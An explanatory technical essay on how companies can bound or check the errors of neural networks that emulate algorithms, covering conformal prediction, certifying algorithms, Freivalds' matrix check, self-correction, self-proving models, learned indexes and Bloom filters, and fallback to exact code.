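*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the distance between inputs instead of a density ratio. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance we would have to move the benchmark inputs to turn them into the real ones. If the penalty for an error grows by at most L per unit of distance, the average penalty rises by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. This bound can cover new inputs as long as they are close to benchmark inputs. It works better for an emulator that outputs a travel time than for one that picks a route, because a one-second change in the input may switch the network from the right route to a very slow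 one. The company must also either set a limit on the Wasserstein distance in advance or estimate the distance from samples.

### Conformal prediction

A company may accept a range that usually contains the right answer. Suppose its emulator predicts travel times. The company runs the reference algorithm on 999 past requests, records how far the emulator was off on each, and finds the 990th smallest error. If that error is 4 minutes, the company reports every new prediction as plus or minus 4 minutes. On average, at least 99 per cent of these ranges will contain the algorithm's answer.

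This method, called conformal prediction, requires the old and new requests to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and 990 of those places lie within the range. The method works for any network, although a poor one will get wide ranges. The 99 per cent is an average over all requests, so the range could be wrong every time for a village that accounts for half a per cent of them.

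*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the method to cases where inputs become more or less common but the answer to each input follows the same rule. Each past request now counts in proportion to its density ratio w, so requests that have become more common carry more weight. The new request also has a weight, which the method assigns to an infinitely large error because nobody knows the real one yet. That error's share of the total is

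w(new) / (w(1) + … + w(999) + w(new)).

If every weight is 1, the share is 0.1 per cent, and the company can still promise 99 per cent. If the new request has a weight of 20 and the others have a weight of 1, the share is 2 per cent. No finite range can then achieve 99 per cent, so the method returns an infinite one. The company can at least see this failure, but that depends on knowing the density ratios, which it usually has to estimate. If it underestimates the weight of an unusual request, it may report a narrow range that is wrong.

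*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard weighted method also requires the new distribution to be fixed in advance, independently of the data already collected, and a closed loop breaks this condition. The paper develops a version that handles several rounds of feedback from outputs to inputs, but the company would still have to know how the feedback changes the probabilities. In Thümmler and Kuroda's star simulation, the network reached states that no correct run produces, so no reweighting of the recorded states could have covered them.

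Other versions relax different assumptions. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) handles some changes in the relation between inputs and answers by combining reweighted old examples with examples from the new source. *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) describes a method that adjusts its target according to how often its recent ranges missed the correct answer. A company could use that method by running the reference algorithm afterward to check the ranges, but customers would already have received the wrong ranges that prompted the adjustment.

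### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can prove some guarantees for arbitrary new inputs if an emulator may decline to answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) gives a learner examples with correct answers from the old source and examples without answers from the new one. The learner produces a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, and a set of inputs on which the classifier will answer. It rejects all other inputs, which a company could send to exact code.

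The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on the old examples. It searches for a second classifier that agrees with h on the old examples but disagrees on many of the new ones. Where they disagree, the old examples are not enough to determine which is right, so Rejectron rejects those inputs and searches again. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small fraction ε of the new examples. Each round rejects more than that fraction, so the search takes fewer than 1/ε rounds.

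This works because the true rule is one of the possible rivals and, like h, gives the correct answer on every old example. If h were still wrong on many of the accepted new examples, the search would find the true rule as a rival and continue. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) summarises the guarantee by saying that, with high probability and for a suitable small ε*, the classifier gives wrong answers on a fraction of less than 2ε* of the new inputs and rejects a fraction of less than ε* of inputs like the old ones.

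The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the family of classifiers Rejectron searches, and that the search finds a strong rival whenever one exists. An emulator can meet the first condition if some setting of its weights reproduces the algorithm exactly. The second is much harder to meet, because training a large network isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. Rejectron may also reject any number of the new inputs, including all of them if they are all unfamiliar.

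*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also considers the case where an adversary, rather than a random source, chooses the new inputs one by one. It notes that the true rule must then belong to the family of candidate rules, because otherwise the answers on the old inputs may have no connection with the answers on the new ones.

A company might prefer a single decision about the whole new source. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner compares samples of old and new inputs and either certifies a low error rate on the new source or refuses to certify. It must usually certify when the two sources are the same, so it can't refuse every time. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach to some neural networks. It makes no assumptions about the new inputs but restricts the old ones, for instance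 by limiting how extreme their values can be. One of its main results covers networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than a processor that repeats its calculation for dozens of rounds.

### Conventional software has bugs too

Companies rely every day on conventional programs that contain bugs and that nobody has proved correct. Defenders of emulators may therefore argue that if testing is good enough for those programs, it should be good enough for a network.

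A tester who can read the code learns more from each test. In a program that adds two numbers by the schoolbook method, for example, the tester can see that every column uses the same instructions and passes only a carry of 0 or 1 to the next. Each of the two digits in a column has ten possible values and the carry has two, so 200 tests cover every case. If the program passes them and its loop visits every column in order, it adds numbers of any length correctly, including those with long carries. The Neural GPU also applied the same operations in every column, but it passed lists of real numbers between columns, and these had far too many possible values to test.

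A program that sorts 16 numbers by comparing pairs of positions in a fixed sequence, swapping any pair that is out of order, can be proved correct by testing it only on lists of 0s and 1s. If the program fails on some list, it leaves a larger number before a smaller number a. If we replace every number in that list that is no greater than a with 0, and every other number with 1, the 0s and 1s end up where the numbers they replaced ended up. The program therefore leaves a 1 before a 0, so it also fails on a list of 0s and 1s. There are only 65,536 such lists, and testing them all covers all 21 trillion orderings of 16 different numbers.

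Both arguments depend on knowing what the program cannot do. The adder can pass only a carry between columns, and the sorter can only compare and swap. If a network merely gives the right outputs on the same 65,536 lists, we can't conclude anything about other lists, because nothing prevents it from treating them differently.

The objection is much stronger for large programs that nobody can analyse in this way. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs needs as many tests for hand-written code as for a network. Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If a program just met this requirement, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. They accepted that testing could be practical for a program that receives one input a day and processes it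 in a tenth of a second, because about 16 months of tests would be enough.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier test results may not apply to the repaired program.

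Changing inputs are also a problem for conventional code. Littlewood and Strigini write that engineers cannot use a program's test results from one environment to predict its reliability in another. Measuring the code does not solve the problem either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as software structure, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. The adder and the sorter avoid this problem because the tester reasons about what their instructions do.

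Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. But Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, still asks what regulators should do about expensive safety analyses that "are so often wrong".

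Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, although in 1993 they knew of none that qualified. Sorting and shortest paths are good candidates for such proofs. A company that replaces a few dozen lines of this code with a network therefore gives up a kind of assurance that testing the network cannot restore. It gives up less when it replaces a large simulator that is itself approximate. For example, Renda and colleagues' surrogate predicted the behavior of real hardware almost as well as the simulator it copied, so an engineer could reasonably judge both by the same measurements.

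## Checking each answer as it is produced

A company can use test results to estimate how often its route planner will fail on requests like those in the test. If checking an answer takes little computation, the company can also check each answer the planner produces and use exact code when the answer is wrong.

### A shortest-path check

Consider a map with four junctions, s, a, b and t, and five one-way roads.

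| Road | Travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| s to a | 2 |
| s to b | 5 |
| a to b | 1 |
| b to t | 2 |
| a to t | 6 |

An emulator gives the shortest times from s as 2 minutes to a, 5 to b and 7 to t. The correct times are 2, 3 and 5. The emulator's answer looks reasonable because the roads from s to b and from b to t do take 7 minutes together, but a driver can reach a in 2 minutes and b in 1 more, so the shortest time to b is at most 3. A short program that checks the road from a to b will therefore reject the answer.

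In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues set out the full check. Let D(v) be the reported time to junction v and c(u,v) the travel time of the road from u to v. The checker confirms that D(s) = 0 and then tests two conditions:

- for every road, D(v) ≤ D(u) + c(u,v)
- for every junction v except s, at least one road into v satisfies D(v) = D(u) + c(u,v).

If every travel time is positive, an answer that passes is correct. The inequality rules out times that are too long. Along the fastest route to v, D can rise by no more than the travel time of each road, so D(v) can't exceed the true shortest time. The equation rules out times that are too short. We can trace a route backwards from v along roads that satisfy it. D falls at every step, so we never visit a junction twice and must end at s. This route takes exactly D(v) minutes, so the true shortest time can't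 exceed D(v). The emulator's answer above satisfies the equation at every junction and fails only the inequality, on the road from a to b.

The check takes about one addition and one comparison per road. Dijkstra's algorithm does a similar amount of work and also keeps track of which unexplored junction is nearest, so the check is only a little faster. To save time, the emulator and the check together would have to be faster than an algorithm that is already fast. The case for a checked emulator is stronger when finding an answer takes far longer than checking it.

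Emulators trained on the CLRS benchmark return pointers instead of times, so a program can add up the travel times along each route and test the inequality on the totals. These totals satisfy the equation automatically.

A company that accepts routes up to 5 per cent too long can relax the inequality to

D(v) ≤ D(u) + 1.05 × c(u,v).

Adding up this inequality along the fastest route shows that D(v) is at most 1.05 times the true shortest time. The relaxed check will reject some acceptable answers, because a single road can break the inequality even when every route is within 5 per cent of the fastest.

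### Certifying algorithms

A driver going to t may want only the route, but the route through b doesn't show whether a faster one exists. The travel times to the other junctions can be used to check this, so they act as a certificate. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm that produces a certificate with every answer a certifying algorithm.

A bug led Mehlhorn and Näher to decide that a program should justify its answers in a way that users can easily check. In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a library of algorithms, added a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The test was based on a method with a sound proof. Two years later a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. They needed some days to find the mistake in the code.

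For a planar graph, the certificate describes a drawing without crossings. For a non-planar graph, it identifies one of two patterns inside the graph: five points all joined to each other, or two groups of three points with every point joined to all three in the other group. The user only needs to understand why these patterns can't be drawn without a crossing. The program can always find a certificate because of a much harder theorem, that every non-planar graph contains one of the patterns, but the user doesn't need to know it.

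McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, which cover most of the problems in an introductory course. For a maximum flow, the certificate is a cut whose capacity equals the flow. For sorting, it can be a list of the positions that the numbers occupied in the input. The checker confirms that each position appears once, that each number in the output matches the input number at its listed position, and that the output is in ascending order. *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) applies the approach to programs that verify other software.

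A checker also makes testing easier, because a company can use it to test its emulator on any input, including every customer request. Ordinary tests need inputs with known answers.

Certificates are necessary because checking an answer without one is often as hard as solving the original problem. Suppose a fast program could check an answer of "planar" or "non-planar" without a certificate. We could run it on any graph with the answer "planar", and the result would show whether the graph was planar. The program would then be a fast planarity test, and nobody would need the emulator.

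### Freivalds' check for matrix products

Some checks need no certificate but use random numbers. Suppose an emulator multiplies two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and returns C. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, so a checker that repeated the calculation would save nothing. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper check. It picks a random vector r, a list of n entries that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether

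A(Br) = Cr.

Each of the three products involves a matrix and a vector, so it takes at most n² multiplications. If C is correct, the two sides always agree.

With semicolons separating matrix rows, the product of [1 2; 3 4] and [5 6; 7 8] is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose the emulator returns [19 22; 43 51] instead. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the check fails. Of the four possible vectors, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

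A wrong matrix of any size passes at most half the time. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong, and fix every entry of r except the j-th. Changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides in row i by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero in both cases. If the checker repeats the test with 20 independent vectors, a wrong matrix has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every time. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method.

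The one-in-a-million figure depends only on the checker's random choices. It applies to every pair of matrices, including a pair an attacker picked to mislead the emulator, as long as the emulator returns C before the checker picks r. The figure also assumes exact arithmetic. If an emulator returns rounded numbers, the checker has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss small errors.

### Correcting an answer with random inputs

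A check can reject a wrong answer without supplying the right one. For a few functions, a program can use the emulator to recover the right answer even if the emulator always gets that input wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld call this self-correction in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1993).

Let f(x) be the last three digits of 37x, where x is a whole number from 0 to 999. If we keep only the last three digits of every sum, f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any r. This makes f a linear function, and we can rearrange the equation as

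f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Suppose an emulator is right on 990 of the 1,000 inputs, and 248 is one of the ten it gets wrong. To find f(248), we pick a random r, say 615, and run the emulator on 248 + 615 = 863 and on 615. If it correctly returns 931 and 755, we subtract and get 176, which is right because 37 × 248 = 9,176.

The random number r is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 inputs, and so is x + r. Each call is therefore wrong 1 per cent of the time, and both are right at least 98 per cent of the time. We can repeat the procedure with a new r each time and take the majority answer.

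| Attempts | Calls to the emulator | Chance of a wrong majority, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 50 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 840 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 12,900 |
| 11 | 22 | 1 in 37 million |

These limits hold for every x, including the ten inputs on which the emulator always fails. The method turns 99 per cent accuracy on average into near-certainty on each input. A consistent mistake on one input can't win the vote because every attempt uses different inputs, whereas Meyerson and colleagues repeated the same question in their Tower of Hanoi experiment.

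The same method can repair multiplication by a network like Price and colleagues', which was reliable on random numbers but not on single digits with many leading zeros. To multiply x by y, a program can split each into two random parts and ask for four products:

(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

To multiply 3 by 7 using two-digit numbers, for example, we might split 3 into 58 + 45, which is 103, and 7 into 91 + 16, which is 107. The four products are 5,278, 928, 4,095 and 720, which add up to 11,021. Because 103 and 107 are each 100 too large, we subtract 100 × 7, 100 × 3 and 100 × 100, leaving 21. If the network's error rate is below 1 per cent on uniformly random numbers, all four products are right at least 96 per cent of the time. Taking the majority answer from 11 attempts would require 44 calls to the network and be wrong less than twice in a million.

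Self-correction relies on a measured error rate, which emulator developers can obtain using the reference algorithm. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also devised a self-test for programs that have no trusted version to compare against. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains the test for the remainder function, which returns what is left after dividing x by a fixed number R. The tester runs the program P on random inputs and checks that P(x₁) + P(x₂) agrees with P(x₁ + x₂). A program that always returns zero would pass this check, so the tester also checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the output. Both checks ignore differences that are multiples of R.

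Few functions allow self-correction. It requires a formula that gives f(x) from the values of f at other inputs and is easier to compute than f itself. Each of those inputs, taken alone, must have the same distribution as the inputs used to measure the error rate. Ordinary addition is linear, so it has such a formula, but the formula is no easier to compute than addition. A program that used it to correct an adding network would have to add and subtract without the network, and so would not need the network at all.

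Warmbrand's list of suitable functions includes remainders, integer multiplication, and the multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite fields, number systems that wrap around as in the example above. *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) extended the approach to both kinds of function. Shortest paths have no comparably simple formula, because random changes to the travel times also change which route is fastest.

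### Training a model to prove its answers

An emulator that returns only answers can be accurate without giving the user anything to check. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained networks to supply the proof as well. (A version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.)

The framework uses interactive proofs, in which a checking program called the verifier may send the model several rounds of queries before accepting or rejecting its answer. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it has two properties. Completeness means that some ideal prover could always make the verifier accept the right answer. Soundness means that for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can make the verifier accept with a probability above a small number s.

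The model has to meet a weaker standard. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answers on at least a share β of inputs drawn from a given source. Such a model is therefore right on at least a share β − s of those inputs. If the source changes, the verifier may reject more answers, which lowers β, but s stays the same. An unusual road map or a deliberate attack can therefore make a self-proving planner less useful without making its accepted answers less trustworthy.

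The experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 252 and 198 it is 18, and the certificate is a pair of numbers, 4 and −5, such that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier confirms this sum and checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. A wrong answer can't pass, so s is zero.

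Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million weights each, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They tested the networks on 1,000 new pairs from the same source.

| Training | Right answers (%) | Answers proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8 | 60.3 |
| Answers and proofs, then verifier feedback | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6 | 96.0 |

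With verifier feedback, the network produced its own proofs and trained further on those the verifier accepted. This took four million rounds of training, compared with 100,000 for the other two methods with proofs. The intermediate steps helped most. They came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the divisor and its certificate. The networks also proved some answers that required more steps than the training examples had shown.

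The network that produced valid proofs most often gave wrong answers for 14 of the 1,000 pairs, and the verifier rejected all 14. It also rejected 26 right answers because their proofs were faulty. A company would have to recompute all 40 with exact code. The network trained only on answers made 2 mistakes, but a user could not have told which answers were wrong.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce certificates, but it does not justify using one for this task. Euclid's algorithm also produces the certificate, and it needs no more than about 20 divisions for numbers of this size. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task. They proved that training on accepted proofs succeeds under certain conditions, but one of these, a form of convexity, does not generally hold for deep networks.

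Training language models on verifier feedback has since become common, and is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Amit and colleagues regard this as a version of their method. Such training improves a model's average performance, but the guarantee applies only if the verifier also checks each answer the model gives once deployed.

Other researchers train the verifier as well as the prover, so they don't have to design a proof system by hand. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trained the two together, aiming for a protocol that would make the verifier more reliable than it was alone, even if the protocol was not mathematically sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) develops this work and contrasts its learned verifiers with Amit and colleagues' hand-written one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*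 (2025) proves a stronger result, in which a learned verifier rejects every false argument about most problems from a given source. Because this guarantee covers only most problems, it still depends on their source, unlike the guarantee of a hand-written verifier.

### Answers with no cheap check

An assignment that satisfies a logical formula certifies that the formula is satisfiable. Nobody has found a kind of certificate for "unsatisfiable" that is always short enough to check quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In the travelling salesman problem, the claim that no shorter round trip exists is similarly hard to certify. Interactive proofs can in principle establish both claims, but the prover may need far more computation than an emulator performs in a single run.

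McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can supply certificates with little loss of speed. Each certificate consists of the program, its proof and a record of the run. A typical emulator has no such proof, so its developer needs a certificate based on the problem itself, and finding one can take years. In 2010, ordinary programs could test in linear time whether a graph stays connected after removing any two nodes, but the best certifying methods known to McConnell and colleagues took quadratic time.

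A checker for a simulation can substitute the network's output into the equations for one time step, but it has to allow some error, and errors small enough to pass can add up over many steps. In Thümmler and Kuroda's star simulation, the density drifted by less than 0.005 per cent at each step but ended up about a fifth too low. A check that allowed an error of 0.01 per cent in each step's density would have passed a steady drift like this one.

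### Errors in the checker

A checker with a bug may accept wrong answers, but checkers are usually much shorter than the programs whose answers they check. LEDA's program for maximum matching, which pairs up as many nodes of a graph as possible, has 280 lines and its checker has 26. The planarity program has 900 lines and its checker has 130. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes how to prove a shortest-path checker correct with proof software.

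Even a short checker can be wrong if its programmer overlooks a condition. The shortest-path check requires positive travel times. Suppose the road from s to u takes 1 minute, and the roads from u to v and from v to u each take 0 minutes. An emulator that reports 0 minutes for both u and v will pass, because each junction's time appears to justify the other's, although the true time to each is 1 minute. McConnell and colleagues prevent this by adding a whole number for each junction to the certificate. This number must increase along every zero-minute road that the emulator uses as a justification.

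The checker also needs its own copy of the input. If a sorting program can overwrite the original list, it can fill both that list and its output with zeros and then pass a check that compares the two.

Sometimes the checker is a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers people who may make mistakes when they question a language model about an answer. The usual soundness guarantee assumes a verifier that carries out every step exactly, so it doesn't apply directly to them.

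### Errors in the problem

A check compares an answer with the problem as the computer has recorded it. Suppose roadworks have closed the road from a to b in the first example, but the database still lists it. The fastest route from s to t is now the 7-minute one through b, as the emulator reported, but the checker will reject this answer and accept a 5-minute route along the closed road.

An exact algorithm would make the same mistake, so the check ensures the emulator is no worse than the program it replaces. When an emulator reads raw data, even this check may be impossible, because the checker may have no list of roads and travel times to test the route against.

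## Keeping exact code behind the model

A checker rejects a wrong answer after the model has produced it. Engineers can also design a program that uses the model only for suggestions about where to look or what to do, and computes the answer with exact code. A bad suggestion then slows the program but can't make the answer wrong.

### A lookup in a learned index

A database index finds a record's position from its key, such as an order number. Most databases use a B-tree, which divides the sorted keys into pages and narrows the search level by level until one page remains. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, pointed out that a B-tree is already a kind of model, because it takes a key and predicts a position to within one page. They proposed using a learned model instead. If F(key) is the model's estimate of the share of stored keys that are no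 larger than the given key, and N is the number of keys, the predicted position is

p = F(key) × N.

Suppose a table holds a million orders, sorted by order number. The numbers run from 1,000,000 to 3,000,000 with irregular gaps, and the model predicts each order's position as (order number − 1,000,000) / 2. Before the index goes into use, an engineer runs the model on every order number and compares predictions with true positions. The true position is never more than 60 places before the prediction or 67 places after it, and the index stores these two limits. A lookup for order 1,824,600 then takes three steps.

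1. The model predicts position 412,300.
2. The stored limits set a search window from 412,240 to 412,367, which is 128 positions.
3. Binary search finds the order inside the window, at position 412,331.

Each comparison halves the window, so the search takes about 7 comparisons, while binary search over the whole table would take about 20. A worse model would need a wider window. If the model were useless, the window would cover the whole table, and the lookup would take about 20 comparisons plus the time spent on the prediction.

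The engineer has tried every key in the table, so the guarantee does not depend on a sample of test inputs. It also covers a lookup for an order that doesn't exist. Every stored key lies inside its own window, so if the search doesn't find a key in that key's window, the table doesn't contain it.

A range request, such as all orders from number 1,824,601 upwards, needs more care because there may be no order with that number. The program then has to find the next higher number, which may lie outside the window if the model sometimes predicts a lower position for a larger key. Kraska and colleagues suggest using a model that can't make this mistake, or widening the window whenever the search ends at its edge.

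Updates can make the stored limits wrong. Suppose someone adds 200 orders with lower numbers. Order 1,824,600 moves to position 412,531, but the window still ends at the outdated limit of 412,367, so the exact search wrongly reports that the order doesn't exist, without raising an error. The original learned index avoided this problem by handling only data that never changed, as Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024) note in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*.

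An index can also do without stored limits. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) describes a search that starts at the predicted position, then checks positions 2, 4, 8 and more places away until it has passed the key. It then runs a binary search between the last two positions checked. If the prediction is off by η places, this takes at most about 2 log₂ η comparisons. In the example, that is about 10 comparisons before the update, when the prediction is 31 places off, and 16 after it, when it is 231 places off. ALEX, a learned index for changing data, uses a search of this kind and leaves gaps between records for new ones.

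Kraska and colleagues first tried a single small network, which took about 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction, compared with about 300 for a B-tree lookup. Much of the delay came from software designed for larger networks. In their later design, a small model at the top picks one of thousands of simpler models, each with its own stored error limits. Straight lines worked best at the bottom level. If a bottom model's largest error exceeds a set threshold, a B-tree can replace it. The index therefore performs about as well as a B-tree even on data that no model fits.

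### The learned Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is a compact test of whether an item belongs to a set. It sometimes returns yes for an item outside the set (a false positive), but it never returns no for an item in the set (a false negative). A database can use one to avoid searching the disk for records that don't exist. A false positive then causes one unnecessary search, while a false negative would make the database miss a record that exists.

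The filter is a row of bits, all initially 0. For each item in the set, several hash functions, which turn the item into seemingly random numbers, each pick one bit, and the filter sets those bits to 1. To test an item, the filter checks whether all of the item's bits are 1. An item outside the set can pass this test if other items happen to have set all of its bits, which produces a false positive.

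A learned Bloom filter puts a model in front of a smaller, conventional backup filter. The model gives each item a score between 0 and 1, and the engineer chooses a threshold. When building the filter, the engineer runs the model on every item in the set and adds those that score below the threshold to the backup filter.

1. If the item scores at or above the threshold, the filter returns yes.
2. Otherwise, the backup filter decides.

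Every item in the set either passes the model's threshold or is in the backup filter, so false negatives are impossible, however poor the model is. If half the items pass the threshold, the backup filter needs only about half the usual space, and the design saves memory if the model takes up less than the other half.

Mitzenmacher (2019), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching*, gives an example with a set of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 999,999. Half of them lie between 1,000 and 2,000, and the rest are scattered. The model accepts every number from 1,000 to 2,000, and the backup filter holds the other 500. If 700,000 is in the set, the model gives it a low score and the backup filter returns yes. If 1,235 is not in the set, the model accepts it anyway and nothing corrects the mistake.

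Let a be the share of queries for absent items that the model accepts, and b the backup filter's false-positive rate. The overall false-positive rate is

a + (1 − a)b.

About 500 absent numbers lie between 1,000 and 2,000. If queries are spread evenly over the full range, a is about 0.05 per cent, and with b also at 0.05 per cent the overall rate is 0.1 per cent. If users ask only about numbers below 100,000, a rises to 0.5 per cent and the overall rate to 0.55 per cent. If they ask only about numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, every absent number gets a yes. (Mitzenmacher's own figures are 0.04 and 0.22 per cent for the first two cases, which imply about 200 absent numbers in the range instead of 500.)

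The model's false-positive rate, a, therefore depends on the query distribution, while the backup filter's rate does not, as long as nobody chooses queries using knowledge of the hash functions. Mitzenmacher proves that a test sample gives a good estimate of the overall false-positive rate if later queries come from the same distribution.

Removing the exact part can save more time, but it removes the guarantee. *Learned LSM-trees* (2025) tested two designs in a database that stores records in levels and searches the levels in turn. Learned filters with a backup used less memory than conventional ones and took the same 95 milliseconds per lookup in a test of one level. A classifier that could skip both the filter and the level cut the lookup time to 49 milliseconds, but it sometimes skipped a level that contained the record.

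### Ski rental

Even a useless prediction adds little time to a lookup in a learned index, but in other problems acting on a bad prediction can lead to a much worse result. Researchers who study algorithms with predictions try to limit that harm, and their standard example is ski rental.

Skis cost 1 dollar a day to rent or b dollars to buy, and the skier doesn't know how many days she will ski. The competitive ratio of a strategy is its cost divided by the least she could have paid if she had known the number of days. If she rents for b days and then buys, this ratio is never more than 2.

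Now suppose a model predicts the number of days. If she trusts it completely and it wrongly predicts a short season, she may go on renting indefinitely, and the ratio has no upper limit. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii describe a compromise, due to Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, with a setting λ between 0 and 1. If the model predicts more than b days, she buys on day λb. Otherwise she waits until day b/λ. (Both are rounded up to whole days.) The competitive ratio is then at most

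1 + min( 1/λ, λ + η / ((1 − λ) × OPT) ),

where η is the error of the prediction in days and OPT is the lowest possible cost.

Consistency is the ratio the algorithm approaches as the prediction error falls to zero, here at most 1 + λ. Robustness is the upper limit on the ratio for any prediction, here 1 + 1/λ. Suppose skis cost 100 dollars, λ is 0.5 and the model predicts a long season. The skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, spending 149 dollars. If the season is long, the lowest possible cost was 100 dollars, so the ratio is 1.49. If she stops after day 50, renting throughout would have cost 50 dollars, so the ratio is 2.98. With λ at 0.1, the limits are 1.1 for a perfect prediction and 11 for the worst.

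No better strategy avoids this trade-off. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) proves that the algorithm's guarantees are the best possible. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) states the same trade-off in another form: an algorithm with robustness r cannot have consistency better than r/(r − 1). *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) extends the limit to the problem of choosing a set of nodes that together touch every link in a graph while the graph is still arriving.

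The robustness limit holds for every input and every prediction, including predictions a network makes on inputs far outside its training range. An engineer can therefore decide in advance how much a bad prediction may worsen the algorithm's performance. But someone has to design and analyse an algorithm with this guarantee for each problem.

### Fallback on an uncertainty score

Many emulators produce the final answer, so no exact step corrects it. An engineer can add a gate that sends any case with a high uncertainty score to the reference algorithm, as in Thümmler and Kuroda's star simulation. This gives a weaker guarantee than a learned index, because a wrong answer with a low uncertainty score reaches the user uncorrected.

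In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) tested this design on simulations of a chemical reaction, a gas with shock waves, and a bouncing ball. Their networks can jump ahead by different lengths of time. The gate compares one jump of length T with two jumps of length T/2. An exact simulation would reach the same state either way, so a large disagreement means at least one of the network's predictions is wrong. Lakshmanan and Chopra used a separate validation set to choose the threshold so that the most uncertain 25 per cent of cases go to the conventional solver.

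At the longest jump, this fallback cut the average error by 43 to 52 per cent compared with the network alone. Deferring a random quarter of the cases would have cut it by about 25 per cent, so the score accounted for roughly half of the improvement. All of the remaining error came from answers the gate had accepted.

We can work out when a fallback saves time. Let e be the time the exact code takes per request, m the model's time, g the gate's time and q the share of requests deferred. Every request goes through the model and the gate, and deferred requests also go through the exact code. The average time is therefore m + g + qe, and the system saves time only if

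m + g + qe < e, or q < 1 − (m + g)/e.

For the gas simulation, the network alone was 26 times faster than the solver on the same processor, so m = e/26. The gate needs two more runs of the network, so g is about 2e/26. The fallback saves time if the gate defers fewer than 1 − 3/26, or 88 per cent, of cases. With 25 per cent deferred, the average time is

(3/26 + 0.25)e ≈ 0.37e,

which makes the system about 2.7 times faster than the solver. For the chemical reaction, the network alone was 72 times faster, but the same calculation gives a speedup of only 3.4. Lakshmanan and Chopra report about 3 overall. With a quarter of cases deferred, even an instantaneous network could not bring the speedup above 4. Each deferred case also takes longer than it would have without the emulator, which matters if every answer has a deadline.

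The formula also shows that no value of q saves time if the model and gate together take as long as the exact code. This was true of the ball simulation, where the solver took less than a millisecond per step and the network was no faster on single cases. In the star simulation, the gate sent at least 96.8 per cent of cells back to the solver, so the network and gate would have saved time only if they took less than about 3 per cent of the solver's time.

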